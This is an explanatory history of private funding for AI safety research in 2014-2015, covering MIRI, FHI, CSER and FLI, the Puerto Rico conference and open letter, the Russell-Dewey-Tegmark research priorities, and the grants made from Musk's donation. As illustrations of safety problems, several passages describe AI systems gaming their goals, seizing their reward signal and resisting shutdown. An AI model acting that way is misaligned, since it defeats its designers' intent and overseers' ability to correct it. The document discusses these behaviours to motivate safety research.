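# How technology leaders and Y Combinator funded and steered AI safety research in 2015

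## Who paid for AI safety research before 2015

In 2015 a few technology founders and Sam Altman, the president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that invests in new companies, put private money into making advanced artificial intelligence safe. Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, gave $10 million for research grants in January. In December he and Altman announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory. The field already had a few institutions and patrons, but budgets were so small that a single donation could substantially change an organisation's finances for the year.

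AI safety research means work on making AI systems do what people intend and avoid serious harm, as distinct from work on making them more capable. Alignment is the part of it concerned with giving a system goals that match human interests. Such goals are hard to specify, because a system can meet a stated goal without doing what people intended. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy VII built a program that learned to play Nintendo games. In Tetris, where the blocks eventually pile up and end the game, the program avoided losing by pausing the game indefinitely. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a 2018 profile of the donor Jaan Tallinn, retells the episode.

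A frozen Tetris game is harmless, but people worried about the same gap between goal and purpose in a much stronger system. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people in 2015 often called human-level AI, would match people across most cognitive tasks, and a superintelligence would exceed them. If such a system pursued a badly written goal, people might be unable to stop it. Some researchers therefore considered advanced AI an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Others thought it was far too early to worry about restricting machines that no one yet understood.

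### Four small institutions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. Its best-known researcher was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who had written more than a thousand articles and blog posts, many of them about superintelligence. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had made his money as a co-founder of Skype, read one of Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 and spent most of a year reading the rest. He then met Yudkowsky for four hours and gave the institute $5,000.

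Tallinn and others then gave larger sums. MIRI's *2013 in Review* itemises its income from March 2013 to February 2014. Jed McCaleb, a programmer who had co-founded the payments company Ripple, gave $525,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP. Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, gave $250,000 and Tallinn gave $100,000. Other individuals, with some matching money from their employers, contributed $690,000. With a few minor items, the total was about $1.66 million. Thiel and Tallinn together supplied roughly a fifth of it, less than the many smaller donors did. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports that the institute raised $1,237,557 in 2014 and attributes the fall to McCaleb's one-off gift the year before. In 2014 the institute hired two research fellows and released 14 technical papers and reports.

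Thiel was a much bigger backer of MIRI than Tallinn in the early years, although the lifetime totals usually quoted for them are nearly equal. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 and Tallinn with $1,631,447, but Tallinn's figure runs to April 2026 and includes matching funds that his gifts attracted. In 2018, Popular Science put Thiel's giving to MIRI at $1.6 million and Tallinn's at a little over $600,000. The MIRI list has no dates, so it doesn't show how much of Thiel's money arrived before 2015.

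Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had a steadier patron in James Martin, an author and consultant on computing, whose money helped the philosopher Nick Bostrom found it in 2005. Martin gave the university more than £70 million in all, but only a small portion went to Bostrom, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The best accounting is in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its long-serving researchers. Martin's school at Oxford paid £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, then £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014 through a programme on future technology. (The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* dates the end of the school's direct funding to 2012, which fits if the programme money counts as indirect.) The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016, and private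 individuals gave £760,000 before 2016.

Not all of that money went to AI safety. FHI spent its early years largely on the ethics of human enhancement, and hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Amlin funded research on whether insurers' shared catastrophe models could fail together. For its first few years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and Sandberg recalls that they sometimes had to work on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". He says this was because academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI started with none of these.

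The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge ran into the same difficulty. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Tallinn announced it in November 2012, before they had premises or long-term funding. Tallinn initially gave close to $200,000, according to Popular Science. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, by CSER's acting manager, says the gift was for lectures, workshops, public outreach, staff time for writing grant applications, and part of the manager's time, which CSER bought from FHI. CSER reported that its main bid, to the European Research Council for a five-year research programme, reached the last round but failed. Two more private donors, Victoria Elenowitz and Matt Wage, covered the coming year's activities. Elenowitz managed an angel investment fund. Wage worked in finance and belonged to effective altruism, a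 movement that tries to find, by evidence and argument, where money and work do the most good.

Public funding remained possible, since the same council later awarded FHI €2 million for a project on uncertainty and precaution. In 2013, though, a new centre for existential risk still relied on gifts from individuals, even with some very eminent people associated with it.

The youngest of the four was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which held its launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 2014, according to its *Our history*. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, lists five founders: Tallinn, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. An unpaid board and volunteers did most of the work, so FLI needed little money. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) names Tallinn as the sole funder of its January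 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. It credits Wage and three other donors, Nisan Stiennon, Sam Harris and Jacob Trefethen, with making the rest of FLI's work possible, but gives no amounts for any of them.

Tallinn had co-founded two of the four institutions and was paying for work at a third, MIRI. He also backed FHI, and had given it more than $310,000 by 2018. He spread his money partly because he did not know which approach would work, and Popular Science describes him funding 11 organisations in the hope that one would succeed. As a result, much of the field depended on his judgement that the problem was real.

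### A broader gift at Stanford

Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher at Microsoft, also funded the study of AI's long-term effects in 2014, with quite different priorities. In 2008 and 2009, as president of the main American association of AI researchers, he had commissioned a panel on the field's future. Its members were broadly optimistic but listed concerns that one meeting could not address. Early in 2014 he proposed a permanent version to Stanford University. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence launched that December and issued its first report in September 2016 (Grosz and Stone, 2018, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*). The endowment is meant to last as long as Stanford does, according to *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016).

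A standing committee runs the study and recruits a panel of experts every five years. The panel spends about a year assessing how AI is affecting people and society, then publishes its findings and recommendations. Horvitz's gift funded periodic assessments by a changing group of scholars, unlike a gift to MIRI, which supported researchers already committed to one problem.

The range of topics was also wide. *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014) lists 18, including privacy, law, warfare, the economy and the philosophy of mind. One is loss of control over AI systems, and a related one is safety and autonomy. Horvitz said that delays in getting useful AI into hospitals, schools and transport were already causing deaths, and judged that these delays would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised. He was open-minded but reserved about superintelligence, saying that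 research might show how to prevent a disaster or might reassure people by showing that one was infeasible.

That was a reasonable position for an AI researcher to hold in 2014, but it later changed. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) included catastrophic outcomes among its ten priorities and named irrevocable loss of human control as one possibility to prepare for. The other nine priorities kept the breadth of the original.

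### What changed in 2014

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, grew out of the AI chapter of a book on existential risk that he had started in 2009. An early manuscript circulated at an FHI conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded London company DeepMind gave a talk. The book's most famous illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. The goal is harmless, but a sufficiently capable machine might use the atoms in human bodies as raw material. Like Murphy's Tetris program, it would be pursuing its goal in a way its designers didn't intend, but nobody would be able to turn it off.

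MIRI and FHI thought *Superintelligence* had helped them raise money. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) credits the response to the book and to FLI's conference with fuelling interest in the subject, and reports that MIRI's 2015 summer fundraiser was its most successful up to then. Sandberg writes that FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success. Both accounts come from the institutions that received the money, and neither quotes a donor. The FHI increase also includes $1.8 million from the grants programme that Musk's gift had created, so some of the book's apparent effect on donors in general could be its effect on Musk.

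The other usual explanation is that early investments in DeepMind first alarmed both Musk and Tallinn about superhuman AI, as Fortune (2020) reports. For Tallinn this can't be right as it stands, because he had been reading Yudkowsky since 2007 and DeepMind did not exist until 2010. The investment probably sharpened a worry he already had and gave him a closer view, since he was also a director of the company, as the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn* notes. The explanation fits Musk better, though Fortune's account is brief and was written years afterwards. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, a company working towards general AI passed from shareholders, some of whom feared the technology, to one of the richest companies in the world.

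Musk also warned about AI in public during 2014, and he could reach people who would never read a book by an Oxford philosopher. He already had ties to the existing institutions. CSER (2015) described him as one of its advisers when it welcomed his $10 million in January 2015.

### Y Combinator and its president

Altman came to the subject through Y Combinator, a startup accelerator. Accelerators take small stakes in groups of new companies and give them advice and contacts for a few months. In 2015, Y Combinator's standard terms were $120,000 for 7% of each company. It had announced these terms in 2014 in *The New Deal* and kept them until the winter 2019 batch (Seibel 2018, *New Standard Deal*). They valued a company with little more than founders and an idea at about $1.7 million. Y Combinator charged no fee and expected the cash to cover a team's business and living costs for at least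 six months. It acknowledged that most founders came for the advice and the network rather than the money.

The returns depend on rare successes. A 7% stake in a company that reaches a value of $1 billion is worth $70 million before later investors dilute it, enough to pay for nearly 600 investments of $120,000. Sramana Mitra's *Is Y Combinator Asking for Too Much Equity* (December 2015) repeats figures that Altman had released: about 900 companies funded, about seven of them worth $1 billion or more, and 300 out of business. A firm on these terms can profit even when most of its investments fail, and its partners get used to backing things that will probably fail.

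The job also came with connections. Dropbox, Airbnb and Reddit had all been through the programme, and until 2014 four venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz and Khosla Ventures, invested in every company that Y Combinator accepted. Y Combinator also drew enough attention that Entrepreneur reported a change in its standard contract, in *Y Combinator Boosts Startup Payout, Keeps Equity the Same*.

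Y Combinator could also give money away, which was unusual for an investment firm. Venture funds mostly invest on behalf of limited partners, outside investors who expect a return. Y Combinator managed a fund that had limited partners but had none itself, which it said left it free to support non-profits. Each non-profit got $50,000 from Y Combinator and, under the 2014 terms, another $50,000 from Teespring, a company that had come through the programme. A research laboratory would cost far more, so Altman would need other people's money to build one.

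## How a conference and an open letter set the research agenda

FLI held a conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Musk attended, eleven months before he and Altman announced OpenAI. Within two weeks of the conference, FLI had published an open letter and a list of research priorities, and Musk had pledged $10 million for research along those lines. The list became the basis for the grants programme, so the people who wrote it had a large say in what research Musk's money would fund.

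### The meeting in San Juan

FLI planned the meeting for at least six months without announcing it and invited no reporters, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The rules barred participants from sharing each other's remarks without permission, which probably made it easier for an established professor to talk about machines outsmarting people. Tallinn paid for the meeting, and CSER helped organise it. FLI counted 79 participants in its annual report, and the group photograph in its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) has the same number of names under it, none of them Altman's.

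The people who had been warning about superintelligence came, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and, as the Future of Humanity Institute reported, much of the research staff of its Oxford programme on future technology. According to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), fewer than five people were working full-time on alignment in mid-2014, so FLI could not have filled a conference with specialists. It also invited people who ran AI laboratories and professional societies. DeepMind's three founders came, as did Thomas Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, the presidents of two of the field's main associations.

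FLI chose organisers whom mainstream researchers would trust. Five of the scientific organising committee's eleven members worked for Google, DeepMind or Microsoft, and none worked for MIRI or FHI. The committee included Horvitz, whose century-long study at Stanford had launched a few weeks earlier.

The programme's four main sessions covered the economy, how and when people might build human-level AI, an "intelligence explosion", and law and ethics. An intelligence explosion would be a rapid, runaway rise in an AI system's ability as it keeps improving itself. Musk spoke in the session on this topic, alongside Bostrom, Tallinn and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman. McMillan (2015), reporting for Wired in *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*, thought it remarkable that someone so famous was addressing a conference on AI ethics.

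Tegmark, FLI's president, wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working", a phrase SuperSummary quotes from his book *Life 3.0*. People who disagree about how worried to be may still agree on research worth starting now. The approach seems to have worked at the conference. Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote its account of the event, had expected to spend the weekend answering objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. Instead, he found that participants quickly agreed that many challenges lay ahead and wanted to work on them together.

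### A letter that was easy to sign

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the letter on 11 January, the date on both its notice, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), and CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The full text is still online as FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), although that page now shows an October date.

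The four-paragraph letter argues that AI research is making steady progress. Once a technique makes money, even small improvements are worth a great deal, so companies invest more and progress continues. As the effects on society grow, the letter says, researchers should work on making AI beneficial as well as more capable. The signatories recommended more research to this end, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

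Few computer scientists, if any, would have opposed the aim of the 2015 open letter. Signing it didn't commit anyone to a date for AGI, to a regulation or to slowing down their own work, and the letter does not contain the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "risk". The founders of DeepMind and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, could sign it without changing their plans. By contrast, FLI's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and strong public support for it. A company building towards superintelligence would have to change its plans to comply.

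CSER counted more than 70 signatories on the day of the letter's release. An early news report, CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, put the number above 1,000. By the time AI Magazine reprinted the letter (2015) in its winter issue, there were nearly 7,000, and FLI counted 8,600 by the end of the year. The letter's page now shows 11,251.

These totals are a poor measure of expert opinion. AI Magazine's editor noted that the signatories included students, artists, film-makers and health-care workers as well as computer scientists. FLI counted AI and robotics researchers separately for its letter on autonomous weapons that summer, but it published no such count for the January letter. The early signatories are better evidence because most of them had a known record in the field.

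Most of the conference participants, including nearly all the AI researchers, are on the list of earliest signatories that AI Magazine printed in order. *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (Conn, 2015), written for FLI, says that "essentially everyone" at the conference had signed by the end of it. This seems slightly overstated, because several people in the group photograph are missing from the list, though they may have signed later. They include Richard Sutton, who gave the overview talk on human-level AI, the economist Robin Hanson, and Google's general counsel, Kent Walker.

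### The research priorities

The letter came with a much longer document of the same title, which describes the proposed research. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote it with Daniel Dewey of FHI and Tegmark. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) credits two of the conference's local organisers, János Kramár and Richard Mallah, with major input to the first draft. Hassabis, Horvitz and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, were among those who commented. The document presents its list of priorities as a continuation of the panel that Horvitz had commissioned in 2008.

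"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" began with economics. It called for research on which jobs machines would take over and in what order, and on whether the gains would go mostly to a few people and the losses fall unevenly by race, class and gender. It suggested studying retraining, minimum wages and a basic income, and whether measures such as GDP would still be useful in a heavily automated economy. The paper also distinguished unemployment from leisure, since people who lose their jobs often become unhappy and isolated even when they have enough to live on.

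The legal and ethical questions covered privacy, autonomous weapons and liability. The authors wrote that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, manufacturers might receive 20,000 lawsuits rather than 20,000 thank-you notes. They meant that lawsuits could ruin the makers of a technology that saved many lives, because the people it saved would not know it had saved them. The conference programme made the same comparison but put annual deaths at 32,000.

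For computer scientists, Russell and colleagues sorted the research under four headings: verification, validity, security and control. A self-driving car can illustrate all four.

Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements. A proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For the car, φ might be that the road is dry and the sensors detect every pedestrian within 50 metres, and ψ might be that the car never hits anyone. Programmers had already proved theorems of this kind about ordinary software, including all of seL4, the core of an operating system. A car is harder to verify because its designers only partly know the roads it will drive on. They might have to settle for proving that it acts correctly given the information it has. For systems that learn from experience, the mathematical guarantees available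 in 2015 mostly applied to unrealistically simple cases, and even then required impractical amounts of data.

A car can pass such a proof and still behave badly, which is the problem of validity. This can happen because φ is false, as when the road is icy and the car slides into a pedestrian. It can also happen because ψ was a poor requirement. If ψ is only that the car never hits anyone, a car that never leaves the garage satisfies it. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again, for ever. This is the same kind of failure as Murphy's paused game of Tetris. Engineers can't rule it out with a proof, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

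Security covers deliberate interference. A hacker who gets into the car's software can make the car crash, even if its designers chose the right requirements. Attackers often get in through bugs, so verification also improves security. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" predicted that attackers would use machine learning, and called for research on using it for defence, for instance to detect intrusions.

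Control is about whether people can step in once the system is running. A self-driving car, for example, may need to hand the wheel back to a driver who has been reading for an hour. Researchers have to work out when it should do so and how much warning the driver needs. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" suggests that cars are a good place to study this.

### Superintelligence as a set of technical problems

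The long-term part of the document covers systems that could match or surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and uses the same four headings. This was clever organisation, because a reader who agreed that a car's designers should worry about control had already accepted most of the argument for taking the long-term version seriously.

Under verification, the new difficulty is a system that rewrites itself. Suppose the car's software could design its own replacement and had to prove that the replacement was safe. A result related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes this difficult, because a sufficiently powerful formal system can't, in the obvious way, establish that a similar system is trustworthy without becoming inconsistent. Russell and colleagues didn't know whether there was a way around this.

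Validity gets harder to ensure because designers can't write down everything people care about. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" pointed out that even translating the law literally into a machine's goals would work badly, since legislators assume that readers share their background values and will apply the rules flexibly. It proposed value learning instead, in which an AI system infers what people want from their behaviour or judgements. A car might watch human drivers and infer that they care about not frightening cyclists as well as arriving on time. A capable enough system trained with rewards might take control of the reward signal instead of doing the task.

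On security, the authors considered defending against the AI system itself, for instance by running it in a sealed "container". Control concerns whether a system will let people switch it off. A car whose only goal is to reach the airport has a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it, even without malice or fear, because it won't arrive if it is stopped. The authors called systems that don't resist such correction "corrigible", and they thought the problem was tractable.

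A computer scientist could work on any of this even if they thought the idea of an intelligence explosion was absurd. The paper mentioned superintelligent machines by name only at the end, where it quoted the earlier panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and suggested that researchers could either extend or criticise MIRI's approach. It also rejected the description of its agenda as "anti-AI".

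Their general argument for starting early was an analogy with home insurance. Researchers disagreed widely about whether human-level AI would arrive in the foreseeable future, but few would say with great confidence that the chance was negligible. People insure their houses against fires that probably won't happen, so a modest investment in research is reasonable too. The paper's example of how experts can be wrong was Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

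I find no fault with the analogy as a case for spending something. 

Comparing safety research to fire insurance doesn't settle how much to spend on it. The comparison is also inexact, because insurance pays out whatever started the fire, while research from 2015 would help only if it still applied to systems that nobody had yet designed.

### Musk's pledge and what each side gained

Musk's donation became public on 15 January. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his announcement: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. Conn writes that Musk had already announced the gift at the end of the conference. Both accounts can be true, since the meeting was private and participants could have heard first.

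His stated reason can't be the whole explanation, because he had been warning about AI throughout 2014, before any of these researchers signed the letter. But when people objected that he was not an AI researcher, he could now answer that he was funding work the field's leaders had asked for.

The researchers gained a new source of money for topics that academic funders had tended to avoid. FLI named 37 winning teams in July, and 17 of their leaders were on AI Magazine's list of the earliest signatories. The overlap may only mean that people who cared about the subject both signed the letter and applied for grants. MIRI gained recognition as well as money. It had written overviews of its technical agenda for the conference, and the long-term part of the priorities document cites at least six of its reports from 2014. The presidents of AI's professional societies endorsed a list that included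 ideas from this small institute outside academia.

FLI probably gained the most. It was less than a year old and now had a $10 million programme to run. Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, reported that Rossi joined its scientific advisory board the same month. But FLI sometimes gave the conference too much credit. In its annual report, FLI treats the first workshop on AI and ethics at AAAI, the American association of AI researchers, as a result of the conference, the letters and the grants. According to Conn, AAAI met in January, only weeks after San Juan, so the workshop's organisers had presumably started planning it well before the conference.

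### How much the signatories agreed on

Selman had spoken at the conference and contributed to both the letter and the priorities document. He told Popular Science that week that one could worry about an AI takeover, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought research on superintelligence was a job for "a few people". He wanted the letter to calm the public and draw attention to nearer-term problems, such as a mortgage lender's software breaking privacy law. Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost entirely about superintelligence.

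Other signatories said much the same in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, published that March. Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, said the field was a long way from building anything that could concern the public. LeCun stressed how difficult human-level AI would be to build. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher in Montreal, was more worried about fear-mongering, which he thought might deter students and investors and even lead someone to attack researchers. The magazine was openly hostile to talk of an AI apocalypse and may have picked its quotations accordingly, but the signatories it quoted were prominent and were giving their own views.

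Musk gave a much stronger warning in the video announcing his gift, saying that some possible outcomes of AI were severe and that in some scenarios human civilisation would not recover. Popular Science's writer, who had just told readers that the letter was harmless, had to add an update conceding that he had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence.

The signatures are therefore good evidence that many leading researchers thought it worthwhile to study how to make AI systems reliable, but weak evidence that they shared Musk's fears. In fairness to FLI, Tegmark had set out to get agreement on projects rather than on the size of the danger, and the document attached to the letter openly discussed machines that resist shutdown. Selman's case suggests that the distinction mattered in practice. By July, he and Russell had become official research advisers to MIRI, whose main concern was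 the problem that Selman had called not that big of a worry.

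## How Musk's $10 million was turned into grants

FLI, an institute run mostly by volunteers, issued its call for research proposals on 22 January 2015, a week after Musk's gift became public. It received about 300 applications and announced the 37 winning teams on 1 July. It planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's money in this round. The other $4 million was to go to whichever areas turned out to be most promising (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

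### The rules of the competition

A request for proposals (RFP) is a funder's public call for research applications that states the topics, rules and criteria. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) required applications to be both "topical" and "impactful".

A topical proposal aimed to make AI more robust or more beneficial to society. FLI refused to fund work that only made AI more capable. It gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was in 2015, but a project could also solve a near-term problem that looked like a first step toward such research. A team working on self-driving cars could therefore compete with a team working on superintelligence, if it could explain the connection.

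Safety research can also improve capability. For example, FLI's email advertising the competition suggested research on helping autonomous systems "fail gracefully", and a robot that fails gracefully is both safer and a better product. Reviewers therefore had to judge each project's main purpose.

Proposals counted as impactful if they promised a lot of good per dollar. Reviewers were to consider factors including scientific merit, feasibility, the team's qualifications and plans for reaching the public. They were also to multiply a project's chance of success by how much success would matter. By that rule, a one-in-ten chance of a result worth $10 million is as good as an even chance of one worth $2 million. FLI was happy to back long shots, much as Y Combinator was with startups.

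FLI also wanted its grants to have a large counterfactual impact, which is the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. It therefore told applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor candidate for the main American science agencies or for corporate research. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) states that FLI would reject fairly mainstream programmes repackaged to fit the call, and would not renew any it had funded by mistake.

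FLI made two types of grant. Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 supported a small team for up to three years. Centre grants of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million paid for setting up a research centre on AI policy. FLI capped overhead, the part of a grant that a university keeps for buildings and administration, at 15%. Applicants didn't need academic credentials, and FLI offered to help those without a university find an organisation to administer their grant.

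The money went to the winners through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, rather than directly from FLI. A donor-advised fund is an account held by a charity, which makes grants on the advice of the donor or of an adviser the donor accepts. FLI was the adviser. It ran the competition and monitored the research through the grantees' reports. The fund paid the universities on FLI's advice, which is why Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, described the 37 teams as "recommended for funding".

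FLI published the name and amount of every award and had a fixed date for starting to pay them, so two complaints that some critics of philanthropy make about donor-advised funds don't apply well here. Coren (2020), in *All the causes Elon Musk's foundation has donated money to since 2002*, explains that donors to these funds get their tax relief immediately, while the money can sit in the fund for decades and the eventual grants can be anonymous. Musk influenced the research through the conditions on his gift. FLI and Open Philanthropy don't describe him choosing any projects himself.

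### From 300 applications to 37 awards

To enter the first stage, applicants for a project grant only had to send FLI a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget and a CV by 1 March. One applicant, Kaj Sotala, discussed his application on the forum LessWrong in a thread titled *Request for proposals for Musk/FLI grants*. He had three possible projects in mind and doubted that he could do rigorous technical work, but applied because the first stage committed him to nothing. The reviewers invited him to submit a full proposal, and he eventually won $20,000, the smallest award.

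Reviewers had picked roughly the strongest quarter of the applications by the end of March, according to Tegmark's *AI grant results* (2015). The selected teams had until 17 May to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre, with a detailed budget. A panel met in late June to decide the final allocations, and could adjust budgets as well as rank proposals. After the announcement on 1 July, the fund had two months for its own checks before the grants began on 1 September. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) lists end dates of August 2016 for the one-year grants and August 2018 for the longer ones.

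The Future of Life Institute counted 16 reviewers in its annual report. It kept the external reviewers' names confidential, as scientific funders usually do, but said that those in the first round were mostly professors of AI, law and economics, with a few industry experts. If 16 people shared 300 short proposals, each would have read about 19, even if each proposal had only one reader.

About 12% of applicants won a grant, but FLI awarded only $7.1 million of the $105 million requested, or just under 7%. (The individual awards in the annual report add up to only $6.7 million, a little over 6% of the requests, and FLI does not explain the difference.) Most rejections came before the second stage. If the quarter of applicants who advanced amounted to about 75 teams, about half of those teams got a grant.

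The success rate by money is lower because the winners received much less than applicants typically requested. The average request was about $350,000, while the average award was about $181,000. A single centre grant of $1.5 million to Bostrom at Oxford raised that average considerably, and the other 36 awards averaged about $145,000.

FLI had expected to spend about half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education, but left itself free to change the split depending on the quality of the applications. Bostrom's policy centre alone received 22% of the itemised total. The four grants for conferences and education together made up less than 7%.

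### Why the terms favoured long projects

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that FLI had to spend Musk's $6 million over three years, at $2 million a year. This condition made short projects expensive. Most applicants wanted roughly the same amount in each year of their project.

If FLI spends the first year's $2 million entirely on three-year projects, they will receive another $2 million in each of the next two years, using the full $6 million. If FLI instead gives $100,000 of the first year's money to a one-year project, three-year projects will receive only $1.9 million a year, and $200,000 will go unspent. The one-year project receives $100,000 but reduces the total for three-year projects by $300,000. A two-year project at the same annual rate would leave $100,000 unspent.

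GiveWell concluded that FLI could hardly have allocated its whole budget if it funded any one-year or two-year projects. This may be slightly too strong, since FLI's rules allowed it to increase successful grants in later years, but FLI couldn't have promised that money to anyone in July 2015.

Open Philanthropy's contribution helped because it did not have to follow the same schedule. Howie Lempel, Open Philanthropy's main contact with FLI, also helped rewrite budgets so that short projects could draw their money over a longer period, and many of the applicants he approached agreed. FLI's accounts are consistent with this. It spent about $2.6 million on AI research grants in 2015, more than Musk's terms allowed for one year, and the extra presumably came from Open Philanthropy.

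The annual payments also caused problems for grantees. FLI issued most of the multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) attributes to the structure of FLI's funding. A committee reviewed each project every year and could cut its budget or end it, which allowed FLI to move money from disappointing projects to better ones. But some grantees said that a single longer grant would have made it easier to plan hires and get their universities to approve them. Open Philanthropy considered this a minor problem.

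### Why the winning budgets were small

After the first round, FLI emailed the finalists, "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget." It told them that reviewers would be tempted to approve many small projects instead of a few large ones. FLI expected a much higher success rate at $250,000 than at $500,000, and a significantly higher rate still at $100,000. This email probably affected the science more than the payment schedule did.

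FLI argued that, because of the 15% cap on overhead, a $250,000 grant could pay for as much research as a considerably larger federal grant, and that a team could start small and apply for more later. Both points are fair, but the first depends on the university agreeing to the cap, and some applicants didn't know whether or when to negotiate it.

Applicants, or the panel, seem to have taken the email seriously. Ten of the 32 project grants were for less than $100,000, supposedly the bottom of the range, and the largest was $342,727. Five were within $2,000 of $100,000. FLI has not published the rejected budgets, so we can't tell whether cheaper proposals had better odds. Open Philanthropy was surprised by how little some of the projects cost. Many ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would have expected one graduate student to cost.

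GiveWell thought the pressure on budgets might have driven good applicants away. A 15-page proposal takes a lot of work, which is less worthwhile for a likely $100,000 than for $500,000. Several finalists told Open Philanthropy they were thinking of withdrawing. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between the rounds. GiveWell suggested this might partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks. This was a significant gap because deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was already behind much of AI's recent progress.

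The evidence that small budgets caused the gap is fairly weak, because Open Philanthropy never got to ask the teams that withdrew why they did. Other explanations are also plausible. FLI said it could not pay for computing facilities, which deep learning needs more than most kinds of AI research. The best deep learning groups could also get money from technology companies, and FLI had told applicants that it wanted to fund work that other funders wouldn't. But all of these explanations suggest that a competition offering small sums and little computing power was better suited to theory, policy and modest experiments than to work on the largest neural networks of the day.

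### Why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000

The Open Philanthropy Project, now called Coefficient Giving, was a joint effort of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff had begun investigating the risks of advanced AI before the San Juan conference, and wanted to know why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged much with the arguments about those risks. When they heard about the conference, they paused the investigation and sent Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who advised the project.

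The conference and the open letter persuaded Open Philanthropy that the problem deserved funding. Open Philanthropy admitted in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it did not know how many signatories thought that losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth researching. If they did, it wrote, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, that was also concerning, because the people best placed to examine the risk might not be doing so. But if the letter supports the same conclusion whatever the signatories believed, it can't be strong evidence of how large the danger is. The possibility that they hadn't thought about the risk works better as evidence that the problem was neglected, which is a good reason for a philanthropist to fund research.

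Musk's $10 million gift made this case for funding less certain, because in March 2015 Open Philanthropy did not know what opportunities would remain after it. Open Philanthropy planned to follow FLI closely to find out. Lempel and Amodei read the first-round applications and concluded that FLI would have to turn down a number of promising ones if it had only $6 million. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. It settled on $1,186,000 at the panel meeting in late June, because that was enough to fund every proposal the panel had put in its strongest group.

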